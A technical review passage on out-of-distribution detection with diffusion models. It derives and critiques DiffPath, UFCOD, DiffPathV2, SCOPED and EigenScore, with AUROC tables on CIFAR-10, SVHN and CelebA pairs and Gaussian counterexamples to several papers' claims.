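Adding Gaussian noise spreads a density in the way that heat spreads through a metal. If s = σ² is the variance of the noise, the density p of the noised data obeys

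∂p/∂s = ½ ∇²p = ½ ∇·(p ∇log p).

Now suppose that every point moves with a definite velocity v instead of receiving random noise. Conservation of probability then requires

∂p/∂s = −∇·(p v).

The two equations agree if v = −½ ∇log p. Moving every point towards lower density at this speed therefore produces the same distribution at each noise level as adding noise at random. Measuring progress by σ instead of σ² multiplies the velocity by 2σ, and the result is the probability-flow equation:

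dy/dσ = −σ ∇log p(y) = ε(y).

The noise prediction is the velocity of the path, so a frozen diffusion model is enough to trace it. The same equation holds for DDPM models once the state is divided by √ᾱ, with σ = √((1−ᾱ)/ᾱ) as before. The DiffPath paper has ᾱ² instead of ᾱ in the numerator of this ratio, which contradicts its other definitions.

Denoising diffusion implicit models (DDIM), a widely used sampler, solve this equation in straight steps from noise to image. DDIM inversion takes the steps in the opposite direction:

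1. Start from the clean image, y₀, at the lowest noise level.
2. Call the network once to get the noise prediction ε(yₙ) at the current level σₙ.
3. Move to the next level: yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + (σₙ₊₁ − σₙ) ε(yₙ).
4. Repeat until the highest noise level.

DiffPath uses ten steps, each with one function evaluation. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, whereas the evaluations in a detector like Barkley and colleagues' are independent and can run in parallel.

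### Rate of change and curvature

Heng and colleagues compute two statistics from the noise predictions along the path. The rate of change is √(Σ‖ε‖²), where ε is the noise prediction and the sum runs over the steps. The curvature is computed the same way, but from the change in the noise prediction between steps. MSMA uses nearly the same information as the rate of change, but keeps the noise levels separate instead of summing over them.

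By the chain rule, the full derivative of the noise prediction along the path is

dε/dσ = J ε + ∂ε/∂σ,

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's output with respect to its input. The product J ε describes how the prediction changes because the image has moved, and ∂ε/∂σ how it changes because the network receives a different noise level. In DDPM's scaling there are two Jacobian products, since the image also shrinks along the way. Computing them requires a backward pass through the network, which doubles the cost and takes much more memory.

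Heng and colleagues say that they drop both Jacobian products and keep only the derivative with respect to time, which they estimate by a finite difference:

[ε(x at t + Δt, t + Δt) − ε(x at t, t)] / Δt.

But the two predictions in this difference come from successive points on the path, so both the image and the timestep have changed. The difference therefore includes the Jacobian terms and measures the total change per timestep, apart from the error of taking finite steps. Leaving those terms out would require calling the network twice on the same image with different timesteps. The paper lists the incomplete derivative as a limitation, but its detector seems to be closer to the full curvature than the paper suggests.

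With a model trained on ImageNet, the rate of change gave an AUROC of 0.856 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, and the curvature gave 0.965. The DiffPath-1D detector uses only the curvature and fits a kernel density estimate to its values for the ID training images.

Both statistics are lengths, so they don't depend on sign. Heng and colleagues tested this with photographic negatives. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, reversing their signs turns an image into its negative, and the negative's path should be roughly the original path with its signs reversed. DiffPath-1D could not distinguish CIFAR-10 images from their negatives, with an AUROC of 0.500.

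DiffPath-6D fixes this by replacing the length with the sums of ε, ε² and ε³ over all pixels and steps, and the same three sums for the finite difference. The first and third powers keep the sign of each component. A Gaussian mixture fitted to these six sums separated the images from their negatives with an AUROC of 0.994.

### Results on twelve pairs

Heng and colleagues compared the two DiffPath versions with their own rerun of MSMA. Both versions below use one model, trained on CelebA, for all pairs, while MSMA uses a separate model for each ID dataset. All three need ten function evaluations per image.

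| ID vs OOD | MSMA | DiffPath-1D | DiffPath-6D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.957 | 0.956 | 0.910 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 1.000 | 0.811 | 0.897 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.615 | 0.545 | 0.590 |
| CIFAR-10 vs Textures | 0.986 | 0.688 | 0.923 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.976 | 0.948 | 0.939 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 0.995 | 0.690 | 0.979 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-100 | 0.980 | 0.933 | 0.953 |
| SVHN vs Textures | 0.996 | 0.932 | 0.981 |
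| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.910 | 0.899 | 0.998 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.996 | 0.666 | 1.000 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-100 | 0.927 | 0.881 | 0.998 |
| CelebA vs Textures | 0.999 | 0.911 | 0.999 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.822 | 0.931 |

DiffPath-6D comes close to MSMA without needing a new model for each task. However, its model was trained on CelebA, which is one of the two datasets in half of the twelve pairs. On the other six pairs, DiffPath-6D averages 0.883 and MSMA 0.918. With a model trained on ImageNet, which is not in any of the pairs, DiffPath-6D averages 0.850 over all twelve.

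With either model, DiffPath-6D's six numbers give a much better average than DiffPath-1D's single number. But DiffPath-1D does better on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, and by a wider margin with the ImageNet model (0.965 against 0.856).

Following the path more accurately doesn't help. With 50 steps instead of 10, the finite differences should be closer to true derivatives, but the average AUROC fell from 0.931 to 0.910. On SVHN vs CIFAR-10 it fell from 0.939 to 0.853, while on SVHN vs CelebA it rose from 0.979 to 0.996. If the curvature of the exact path distinguished the datasets, a better approximation should improve detection on most pairs.

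All three detectors perform close to chance on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100. Heng and colleagues also ran two near-OOD tests from OpenOOD, a public benchmark, using the ImageNet model. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, DiffPath-6D averaged 0.607, compared with 0.907 for a nearest-neighbour detector that uses a classifier's features. With TinyImageNet as ID data, it averaged 0.845 and beat all four classifier-based detectors, the best of which reached 0.818. TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so the base dataset contained the ID data in that test.

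*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (Abdi, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to medical images, using only five steps. It adds up the noise predictions and measures the length of the total, and does the same with the finite differences. If the steps are equally spaced, the intermediate predictions cancel in the sum of the differences, leaving only the change from the first prediction to the last. With one pretrained model for colour images and another for greyscale ones, the average AUROC over six medical benchmarks was 0.833 for unfamiliar classes within a dataset and 0.937 for images from other datasets, compared with 0.758 and 0.774 for a reconstruction detector.

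*Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) tested DiffPath-6D on scientific data, where it did slightly better than a generative model trained specifically to recognise out-of-distribution inputs. No pretrained diffusion model existed for these data, so the comparison required training one from scratch on the ID data.

### What the theory supports

Heng and colleagues justify their statistics with an identity for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Take two distributions φ and ψ, add noise to both, and let ε_φ and ε_ψ be the exact noise predictions for each. In the additive form,

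KL(φ‖ψ) = ∫ (1/σ) E‖ε_φ(y) − ε_ψ(y)‖² dσ,

where σ runs from zero to infinity and y is a noised sample from φ. (The paper weights the integrand by g²/σ_t, with g the strength of the noise process, but its own definitions lead to g²/σ_t², which gives the version here.) The Gaussian example confirms the identity. With the faded images, N(0, 0.04 I), as φ and the ID data, N(0, I), as ψ, the integral comes to 3,470 nats, the same as the average that the complexity-corrected likelihood gave these images.

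The identity compares two noise predictions at the same point, but DiffPath compares one network's predictions at different points, so the identity does not apply to it. Using the same network for both φ and ψ would make the difference inside the integral zero for any two datasets. But Abdi and colleagues state that the identity remains valid regardless of the data used to train the network. In their own tests, the training data mattered a great deal. The AUROC for detecting pneumonia was 0.868 with a model trained on other medical images and 0.456, below chance, with one trained on ImageNet.

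A large KL divergence between the ID and OOD data doesn't guarantee that their noise predictions differ in length. Suppose the ID data follow N(a, I), the OOD data follow N(−a, I), and the network is exact for N(0, I). The KL divergence is 2‖a‖², which can be arbitrarily large. But the OOD data and their noise predictions are mirror images of the ID data and theirs, so the lengths have identical distributions and the AUROC is 0.5. CIFAR-10 and its negatives are a real example. Heng and colleagues give a Gaussian example in which both statistics are proportional to the length of the mean, and conclude that distributions further apart are easier to separate. This holds when the means have different lengths, but a and −a have the same length however far apart they are.

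They are right, however, that the theorem does not determine which of two datasets has the larger statistic, which is why they fit a density. In the Gaussian example at σ = 1, the exact noise prediction is half the noised input, so its mean square per pixel value is 0.50 for ID images and 0.26 for faded ones, the same as the reconstruction errors. A detector that flags high values therefore fails here too, but one that uses a density fitted to the ID values would flag the faded images, which lie about 19 standard deviations below the ID mean.

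Those figures are for random noise. On the deterministic path, the equation dy/dσ = σy/(1 + σ²) has the solution y = x√(1 + σ²), so the noise prediction at σ = 1 is x/√2. Its mean square is 0.50 for ID images and 0.02 for faded ones, an even wider gap than with random noise.

In the Gaussian example, with DDPM's scaling, the state on this path equals x at every noise level. An ID image is already standard Gaussian noise, so it doesn't need to change. A faded image doesn't change either, so it never becomes standard noise, and the detector works for that reason. By contrast, Heng and colleagues found it surprising that their models mapped unfamiliar images approximately to standard noise, though traces of the original sometimes remained.

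Every noise prediction on the path is a fixed multiple of x, so the rate of change and the curvature are both fixed multiples of ‖x‖, which also determines the likelihood. The path therefore adds no information here, and all of the improvement over the likelihood comes from the two-sided test, as it did with typicality. Real networks respond to images in far more complicated ways, but some of DiffPath's advantage may also come from the two-sided test. The likelihood's poor result on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN came from a one-sided test, and a fairer comparison would also fit a density to the likelihoods.

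DiffPath-6D can detect some images that DiffPath-1D misses. The image in which every pixel equals 1 passed the typicality test and would also pass DiffPath-1D, because its length is typical of ID images. In this example, DiffPath-6D's six numbers are multiples of the sums of x, x² and x³, where x is a pixel value. The sum of x is 3,072 for this image, while for ID images it varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 55, so DiffPath-6D detects the image easily. It still misses a checkerboard of +1 and −1, because the three sums are 0, 3,072 and 0, which are exactly the ID averages.

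### Path Energy and Dynamics Energy

Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry over Density*, propose a simpler detector called UFCOD, which doesn't use DDIM inversion. It draws one sample of random noise and mixes it with the image at ten noise levels. The network, trained on CelebA, then predicts the noise at each level. Two numbers summarise the predictions:

- Path Energy is the sum of ‖ε‖² over the levels.
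- Dynamics Energy is the sum of the squared differences between predictions at neighbouring levels.

Because the noise is the same at all ten levels, a network that recovered it perfectly would give the same prediction each time, and the Dynamics Energy would be zero. The Path Energy would be ten times the squared length of the noise sample, whatever the image.

To judge a new image, UFCOD measures the distance d from its pair of numbers to the pairs of about 100 ID reference images. It combines these distances into a soft minimum,

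−T log Σ exp(−d/T), with T = 0.5,

which depends mostly on the nearest references. A large result means that no reference image has similar energies.

Li and colleagues claim that both energies are always higher for OOD inputs. They argue that the network predicts accurately on ID images, which keeps the energy low, and erratically on OOD images, which raises it. They concede in the appendix that this is an intuition and not a proof. The Gaussian example contradicts their claim, since both energies are lower for the faded images. The Dynamics Energy is lower because each difference between neighbouring levels is a weighted sum of image and noise, with the same weights for every image, so a fainter image contributes less.

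For ID data, accuracy in fact raises the Path Energy. The ideal noise prediction is the average of the noise samples that could have produced y, so the noise variance, which is 1 per pixel value, splits into two parts:

1 = mean squared prediction + mean squared error.

In the Gaussian example, both parts are 0.50. The more accurate the ideal network is on its own data, the smaller the second part and the higher the energy.

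UFCOD's measurements on real images also contradict the claim. CelebA, the dataset used to train the model, had the highest mean Path Energy at 5.62, compared with 4.21 for CIFAR-10 and 3.87 for SVHN. The claim also can't hold for every pair of datasets under a single fixed model, because swapping the in-distribution and OOD datasets reverses the comparison. If SVHN images have lower energies than CIFAR-10 images, the OOD energy is lower when SVHN is the OOD dataset and higher when CIFAR-10 is.

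The detector doesn't depend on the claim, because an image whose energies are too low is as far from the references as one whose energies are too high. Li and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.937 on the same twelve pairs, compared with 0.931 for DiffPath-6D, but this difference is too small to mean much. They also report different AUROCs in their table and their text, respectively 0.883 and 0.954 for CIFAR-10 vs Textures, and 0.547 and 0.774 for CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100. Still, if random noise does about as well as DDIM inversion, the deterministic path is probably not essential.

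In a separate comparison, with CIFAR-10 and SVHN as ID data, Li and colleagues found that the two energies averaged 0.908, while six numbers like DiffPath's averaged 0.874. The first powers alone reached 0.606 and the third powers 0.655. Their proof that squares are optimal relies on the same doubtful claim, because it assumes that the noise predictions are Gaussian and that OOD inputs only increase their variance. Squares also discard the sign, so UFCOD would probably miss photographic negatives, as DiffPath-1D did.

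### Weighting the errors by structural similarity

DiffPath and UFCOD measure the noise prediction without checking whether it is correct. Abdi, Valiuddin and colleagues, in *Zero-Shot Image Anomaly Detection Using Generative Foundation Models*, from the same group as the medical detector, use its error instead. Their detector, DiffPathV2, works as follows:

1. At each step, compute the squared difference between the predicted and the true noise for every pixel.
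2. Add up the noise predictions from all the steps, and compare the total with the input image using SSIM, the older similarity measure that also appears in reconstruction detectors. This gives a similarity value for each pixel.
3. Multiply each pixel's errors by 1 − SSIM, so that pixels where the total looks unlike the image count for more.
4. Compute six numbers from the first three powers of the errors and of their changes between steps, and fit a Gaussian mixture to the values of ID validation images.

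The paper is unclear about where the true noise comes from. The pseudocode obtains both the predicted and the true noise from DDIM inversion, but inversion adds no noise, so there is no true noise to compare the prediction with. Elsewhere the paper describes ordinary random noising. With random noising, the squared error is the denoising error of a single step divided by σ², the same quantity that one-step reconstruction detectors use. This error can be smaller for OOD images than for ID images, although the Gaussian mixture should still detect values that are too small.

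The weighting has a very uneven effect. All of these results use a model trained on CelebA:

| ID vs OOD | Errors only | Errors weighted by 1 − SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.934 | 0.949 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.527 | 0.994 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.911 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-100 | 0.999 | 0.798 |
| CelebA vs Textures | 0.999 | 0.802 |

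The weighting raises the average over all twelve pairs from 0.930 to 0.946. The second figure is the mean of the individual values; the average printed in the paper is 0.949. The whole gain comes from CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100. Without this pair, the weighting lowers the average from 0.967 to 0.942.

The detector's AUROC of 0.994 on that pair is far higher than those of the other path detectors, none of which gets much above 0.6. But with a model trained on ImageNet, the same detector scored 0.001. It separated the two datasets almost perfectly but ranked them in the wrong order, even though it had fitted a density to ID images to determine which values are normal. Abdi and colleagues also ran a likelihood-based detector, which scored 1.000 on this pair with the ImageNet model and 0.000 with the CelebA model. In Heng and colleagues' tests, the likelihood scored close to chance on this pair.

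Differences in content are unlikely to explain why two such different statistics both separate two very similar collections of photographs this cleanly. The experiment may have prepared the two sets of images differently, for example by scaling their pixel values differently, though this is a guess. To check, one could split CIFAR-10 in two, load one half with the code used for the OOD data, and run the detector on the two halves. If both halves are prepared the same way, the AUROC should be close to 0.5.

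## Measuring curvature and posterior covariance

The path detectors use the network's noise predictions. SCOPED and EigenScore also use the network's Jacobian, which describes how the output changes when the input changes slightly. For a CIFAR image the Jacobian has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, about 9.4 million, so both detectors use a summary of it. SCOPED uses the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, and EigenScore uses the largest eigenvalues.

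### The score–curvature ratio

Let s be the score, ∇ log p, of a density p. The curvature is

κ = −Tr ∇² log p,

which adds up the second derivatives of the log density along all the axes and reverses the sign. It is positive near a peak, where the density falls in every direction. Differentiating log p twice gives

∇² log p = ∇²p / p − s sᵀ.

Now average both sides over samples from p. The first term on the right becomes the integral of ∇²p, which is zero if the density fades out smoothly at infinity. Taking the trace of the rest gives

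E‖s‖² = E κ.

The squared length of the score and the curvature therefore have the same average over the data. Barkley and colleagues base SCOPED on their ratio for a single input,

T(x) = ‖s(x)‖² / κ(x),

and expect it to be close to 1 for typical samples from p.

The identity doesn't guarantee that T is near 1 for a single input, because it only equates two averages. For one-dimensional data from N(0, 1), the score is −x and the curvature is 1, so T = x². The average of T is 1, but only about a quarter of samples have a T between 0.5 and 1.5. In 3,072 dimensions with independent pixel values, T is the average of 3,072 such squares, and its standard deviation falls from 1.41 to 0.026. So T is reliably near 1 for single inputs only if it averages many roughly independent contributions. Neighbouring pixels in real images are strongly related, so T should vary more than in the independent case.

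In the earlier Gaussian example at σ = 1, the score of the noised ID data is −y/2, and κ is 3,072/2 = 1,536 everywhere. The squared length of the score averages 1,536 for ID images and 799 for the faded OOD images, so T is about 1 for ID images and 0.52 for faded ones. A test that flags only large values of T would miss the faded images, so SCOPED fits a kernel density estimate to the ID values of T, as DiffPath-1D does for its own statistic.

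The image in which every pixel equals 1 still passes, because its length is typical of ID images.

#### What the denominator adds

Because κ is constant in this example, T is a fixed multiple of ‖y‖² and contains no more information than the length of the noise prediction. The denominator helps when the ID data contain different groups. Suppose half of the ID images follow N(0, I) and the other half are faded images that follow N(0, 0.04 I), with σ = 1 as before. The squared length of the score is about 1,536 for the first group and 2,954 for the second, but T is about 1 for both because the curvature is higher around the faded images.

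An OOD image with too much contrast, whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 1.69, also has a squared score of about 2,954. A detector that used only the score's length could not distinguish it from a faded ID image, but its T of 1.92 is far outside the normal range.

#### A model trained on other data

The identity holds for the noised base dataset, the data the diffusion model was trained on. Barkley and colleagues use the same CelebA model as DiffPath for all their image tests, so when CIFAR-10 is the ID data, there is no theoretical reason to expect T to be near 1 or any other single value. They accept that the raw values are not comparable across datasets, models and noise levels, and rely on the density estimate instead. The theory motivates the choice of statistic, but calibration is still needed to find which values are normal.

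### Estimating the trace from one random direction

Computing the trace exactly would take 3,072 products of the Jacobian with a vector, one for each diagonal entry. Hutchinson's estimator replaces them with a product in a random direction. Draw a vector u whose entries are independently +1 or −1. For any square matrix A,

uᵀAu = Σ Aᵢᵢ + Σ Aᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ,

where the second sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j. The products uᵢuⱼ average to zero, so the average of uᵀAu is the trace.

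Automatic differentiation can compute the Jacobian–vector product Au without building A, using about as much compute as one extra forward pass. The dot product of u and Au then estimates the trace. In the Gaussian example, A is a multiple of the identity matrix and one draw gives the exact trace. In general, the error of a single draw depends on the off-diagonal entries, and averaging several draws reduces it.

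For an image, SCOPED proceeds as follows:

1. Add noise to the image at timestep 1, and separately at timestep 300.
2. At each timestep, call the network once for the score and compute one Jacobian–vector product for the curvature.
3. Form T, and multiply it by a sign factor.
4. Look up the negative log density of the result among the ID values for that timestep.
5. Keep the larger of the two results.

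### The sign factor and the results on nine pairs

The sign factor is +1 or −1, matching the sign of the sum of the score's components. Barkley and colleagues introduce it to resolve a "global sign ambiguity", which arises because squaring the score removes its sign while the trace keeps its sign. But choosing one sign convention for the score already fixes the sign of the ratio, and the factor is not global because it varies from input to input.

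It is easier to understand as an extra feature, a single bit that indicates whether the network would make the noised image brighter or darker overall. DiffPath-6D's sum of first powers contains similar information. In the Gaussian example the bit is random, so the ID values of T form two peaks, at +1 and −1, and the values for the faded images cluster around +0.52 and −0.52.

The factor has a large effect on several pairs. These AUROCs all use timesteps 1 and 300:

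| ID vs OOD | SCOPED | SCOPED without the sign factor |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.814 | 0.850 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.940 | 0.899 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.468 | 0.863 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.996 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-100 | 0.959 | 0.997 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.924 | 0.602 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.995 | 0.987 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-100 | 0.961 | 0.634 |
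| Average | 0.892 | 0.870 |

Barkley and colleagues say the factor is necessary for stable results on images, and it does raise the average AUROC. Nearly all of the gain comes from the two pairs with CelebA as ID data and CIFAR images as OOD data. The factor lowers the AUROC on five of the other seven pairs, including CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, where it falls from a good result to slightly below chance.

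However, this result depends heavily on the timestep. Replacing timestep 300 with 200 lowers the AUROC from 0.863 to 0.408 without the sign factor, but raises it from 0.468 to 0.812 with the factor. Someone with only ID samples could not tell which of these four versions to use. Such large changes between two similar datasets also suggest that the detector may be responding to something other than image content.

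On the same nine pairs, DiffPath-6D averages 0.918 and MSMA 0.928, so Barkley and colleagues are right to describe SCOPED as approaching the accuracy of the strongest methods. On the four pairs that don't include CelebA, the base dataset, SCOPED averages 0.805 and DiffPath-6D 0.848. A later comparison by Javid and colleagues was less favourable to SCOPED, with AUROCs that average 0.803 over the nine pairs and a score of 0.658 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN.

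### From the Jacobian to the posterior covariance

The denoiser returns the average of the clean images that could have produced y, and the posterior covariance describes how those images vary around that average. The trace of the covariance is their total variance, and its largest eigenvalue is their variance in the direction in which they vary most.

Miyasawa's identity makes this covariance available from the denoiser. The weight of a clean image x in the average is proportional to

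p(x) exp(−‖y − x‖² / 2σ²).

When y moves slightly, the exponential favours the clean images that lie in the direction of the move. After renormalising, the relative change in the weight of x is (x − D(y))/σ² per unit of movement. The derivative of the average is therefore

∂D/∂y = E[x (x − D(y))ᵀ | y] / σ² = Cov[x | y] / σ²,

and multiplying by σ² gives Miyasawa's identity:

Cov[x | y] = σ² ∂D/∂y.

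The more a small change in y moves the denoiser's output, the more the plausible clean images differ from one another.

SCOPED's curvature contains the same information. Differentiating Tweedie's formula gives ∂D/∂y = I + σ² ∇² log p. Taking the trace and using Miyasawa's identity gives

σ²κ = d − Tr Cov[x | y] / σ²,

where d is the number of dimensions. The squared length of the noise prediction is σ²‖s‖², so the ratio becomes

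T = ‖ε(y)‖² / (d − Tr Cov[x | y] / σ²).

The identity behind SCOPED is another form of the variance split from the previous section. T compares the actual size of a noise prediction with the size that the model's uncertainty implies. In the Gaussian example, the trace of the covariance is 1,536, so the denominator is 3,072 − 1,536 = 1,536, and the faded images again get 799/1,536 = 0.52.

### EigenScore

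Shoushtari and colleagues train a diffusion model on the ID data and use the largest eigenvalues of the posterior covariance as their statistic. They find them by subspace iteration, which needs only ordinary calls to the denoiser:

1. Noise the image to get y, and choose three random directions.
2. For each direction v, compute [D(y + cv) − D(y − cv)] / 2c with a small c. This approximates the product of the Jacobian and v.
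3. Make the three resulting vectors perpendicular to one another and rescale them to length 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new directions.
5. Multiply the lengths of the last difference quotients by σ² to get the three eigenvalues.

Each repetition stretches a direction most along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, so the directions gradually turn towards them. Without step 3, all three would end up pointing along the first eigenvector. EigenScore repeats the calculation for several noise draws and noise levels and sums the leading eigenvalues. The EigenScore paper argues that a large sum indicates an OOD input.

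Most of the useful information seems to be in the first eigenvalue. With the same noise levels for every pair, using one eigenvalue gave an average AUROC of 0.840, and using three gave 0.834. Detection worsened as the noise increased. The 2025 preprint explains this with a lemma that all eigenvalues approach σ² at high noise.

The lemma is wrong, as the Gaussian example shows. Each eigenvalue in that example is σ²/(1 + σ²), which approaches 1 as σ grows. At σ = 10 it is 0.99, not the 100 that the lemma implies. The proof bounds ∇² log p by a constant divided by σ², then treats σ² times this bound as if it shrank to zero, although the product is constant. When the noise hides almost everything, any image from the ID data is a plausible clean image, so the posterior covariance approaches the covariance of the whole ID dataset. The practical conclusion still holds, because this limit is the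 same for every input.

### Results on twelve pairs

The preprint's average AUROC was 0.869, but with a different selection of noise levels for almost every pair. Shoushtari and colleagues chose these settings on validation sets of 500 ID and 500 OOD images, which someone building a detector would not have. With the same settings for all pairs, the average was 0.834.

Javid and colleagues, one of whom led the work on EigenScore, later listed an average of 0.838. The table compares their figures with the preprint's tuned ones and with DDPM-OOD, the reconstruction detector that combines a hundred noise levels and two distances:

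| ID vs OOD | EigenScore, tuned per pair (2025) | EigenScore (2026) | DDPM-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.884 | 0.880 | 0.618 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.825 | 0.810 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.885 | 0.873 | 0.642 |
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 0.652 | 0.642 | 0.462 |
| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 0.683 | 0.661 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR-100 vs CelebA | 0.700 | 0.427 | 0.496 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.963 |
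| SVHN vs CIFAR-100 | 0.981 | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.922 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-100 | 0.944 | 0.944 | 0.928 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.896 | 0.888 | 0.992 |
| Average | 0.869 | 0.838 | 0.817 |

Most of the difference between the two EigenScore columns comes from CIFAR-100 vs CelebA. The tuned version used timesteps 450 and 500 for this pair, but much lower ones for most other pairs. With timesteps between 100 and 300, the preprint's own AUROC was 0.448, below chance.

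The claimed improvement over the best competitor has shrunk accordingly, from up to 5 per cent in an earlier abstract by Shoushtari and colleagues to up to 2 per cent in the abstract in the published proceedings. These figures match the gaps between EigenScore's two averages and DDPM-OOD's 0.817.

EigenScore looks much better when compared with plain squared error. In the preprint, scoring inputs by the denoiser's squared error averaged 0.652, while scoring them by the three leading eigenvalues averaged 0.834, with the same noise levels and number of noise draws. But squared error is a weak baseline, as the reconstruction detectors showed. DDPM-OOD, which adds a perceptual distance to squared error, does nearly as well as EigenScore on average.

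The two detectors fail on different pairs. EigenScore is better by 0.26 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, where most diffusion-based detectors score around 0.6 or less, and by 0.23 on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA. DDPM-OOD is better by 0.10 to 0.21 on all three pairs with SVHN as OOD data.

EigenScore's AUROCs are above 0.98 when SVHN is the ID data, but range from 0.661 to 0.888 when it is the OOD data. The likelihood and the squared error showed a similar asymmetry in earlier tests, although they often fell below chance when SVHN was the OOD data. Using eigenvalues reduces the problem with simple images like SVHN's but doesn't eliminate it.

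### Must the covariance be larger for OOD inputs?

Shoushtari and colleagues argue that the trace and the leading eigenvalues of the posterior covariance are consistently larger for OOD inputs. Their argument starts from the identity for the KL divergence that DiffPath also uses. Written with denoising errors, it is

KL(OOD‖ID) = ∫ (1/σ³) [error of D_ID − error of D_OOD] dσ,

where both errors are squared errors on OOD data, D_ID is the ideal denoiser for the ID data, and D_OOD is the ideal denoiser for the OOD data. The more the distributions differ, the more the ID denoiser loses through being the wrong one. For an ideal denoiser, the expected squared error equals the expected trace of the posterior covariance. A distribution shift should therefore increase the covariance.

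This conclusion doesn't follow, because the integral compares two denoisers on the same OOD data, whereas a detector has one denoiser and has to compare OOD inputs with ID inputs. As the decomposition of the error gap showed, the ID denoiser can do worse on house numbers than a denoiser made for them, yet still do better on house numbers than on photographs.

Inferring the covariance from the error also fails for OOD inputs, because the two are equal on average only if the inputs come from the distribution for which the denoiser is ideal. For an OOD input, the covariance under the ID model describes the uncertainty there would be if the input had come from the ID data. The denoiser's actual error can be larger or smaller.

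All of these quantities have exact values in the Gaussian example at σ = 1. Per dimension:

| Quantity | ID images | Faded OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the ID denoiser | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Squared error of the OOD denoiser | – | 0.04 |
| Posterior variance under the ID model | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On the faded images, the ID denoiser's error exceeds the OOD denoiser's by 0.22, as it must for the argument to hold. But the ID denoiser's error is smaller on the faded images than on ID images, and the posterior variance is the same for both sets of images.

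The variance is the same because the denoiser is linear. Its output is y/2, so its Jacobian is I/2 at every point, and Miyasawa's identity gives a covariance of I/2 for any input. EigenScore would therefore have an AUROC of 0.5 in this example, however far the OOD data were from the ID data. Giving the pixels different variances or correlations would not change this, since the ideal denoiser for any Gaussian distribution is linear apart from a constant shift. Javid and colleagues make the same observation about their own Gaussian example.

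SCOPED does detect the faded images here, but only through its numerator. Its curvature is as constant as the covariance.

### Clustered and curved data

The posterior covariance can only distinguish inputs if the denoiser is nonlinear, so the ID data must have some structure that a single Gaussian lacks. Clusters are one possibility. Suppose the ID data consist of several clusters, and that given y, cluster k is the source with probability wₖ. If the plausible clean images in cluster k have mean mₖ and covariance Cₖ, and m is the overall mean, the posterior covariance is

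Cov[x | y] = Σ wₖCₖ + Σ wₖ(mₖ − m)(mₖ − m)ᵀ.

The second sum is close to zero when y clearly belongs to one cluster. It grows when several clusters are plausible, as they may be for an OOD input that lies between them.

The two-sheet model has this structure, with ID data at coordinates +1 and −1 and OOD data at 0. The variance of the plausible clean coordinates is 1 − tanh²(y/σ²). At σ = 0.3, it averages almost zero for ID points and about 0.23 for OOD points. At σ = 3, the averages are about 0.90 and 0.91. The variance is still higher for OOD points at high noise, where the reconstruction error ranks the two groups in the wrong order, but the difference is too small to be very useful.

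Javid and colleagues also prove that, in this model, the sum of the K largest eigenvalues is enough if the K-th largest posterior variance within a sheet is smaller than a quarter of the squared distance between the sheets. For sheets at +1 and −1, this limit is 1. Above the limit, the guarantee no longer applies, because the K largest eigenvalues may all come from variation within the sheets, and their sum would then miss the uncertainty between them.

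The proof covers only OOD data that lie midway between the sheets. For OOD data on the far side of a sheet, the order reverses, and ID points have the higher posterior variance. For example, with σ = 1 and OOD points at coordinate 3, the posterior nearly always puts most of its weight on the sheet at +1, so the variance averages about 0.05, compared with 0.45 for ID points. Reconstruction error detects these OOD points easily, since the denoiser moves them to about 1 and the squared error is close to 4.

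Curved data behave similarly. Suppose the ID data lie on a circle of radius 1 and σ = 0.3. A noised point at the centre is equally likely to have come from any point on the circle, and the total posterior variance is 1. For a noised point on the circle, only a short arc is plausible and the variance is 0.09. At a distance of 3 from the centre, the variance is 0.03. An OOD input therefore has a higher variance than ID inputs if it lies inside the bend, and a lower variance if it lies outside.

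The good result on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 may be because the ten classes of CIFAR-10 form clusters and unfamiliar objects often fall between them. The hundred classes of CIFAR-100 would leave fewer gaps, which could explain why the reverse pair, with CIFAR-100 as ID data, reaches only 0.642. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

Measurements on trained networks confirm that the posterior covariance does not always increase for OOD images. Javid and colleagues perturbed noised images at timestep 100 in 32 random directions and measured how strongly the denoiser's output changed. By Miyasawa's identity, this response reflects the posterior covariance. On the pairs involving SVHN, the average response was about the same for OOD images as for ID images, or lower. EigenScore still detects SVHN images better than chance, possibly because subspace iteration finds the leading eigenvectors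 much more accurately than 32 random directions can in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

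## Measuring symmetry and the response of internal features

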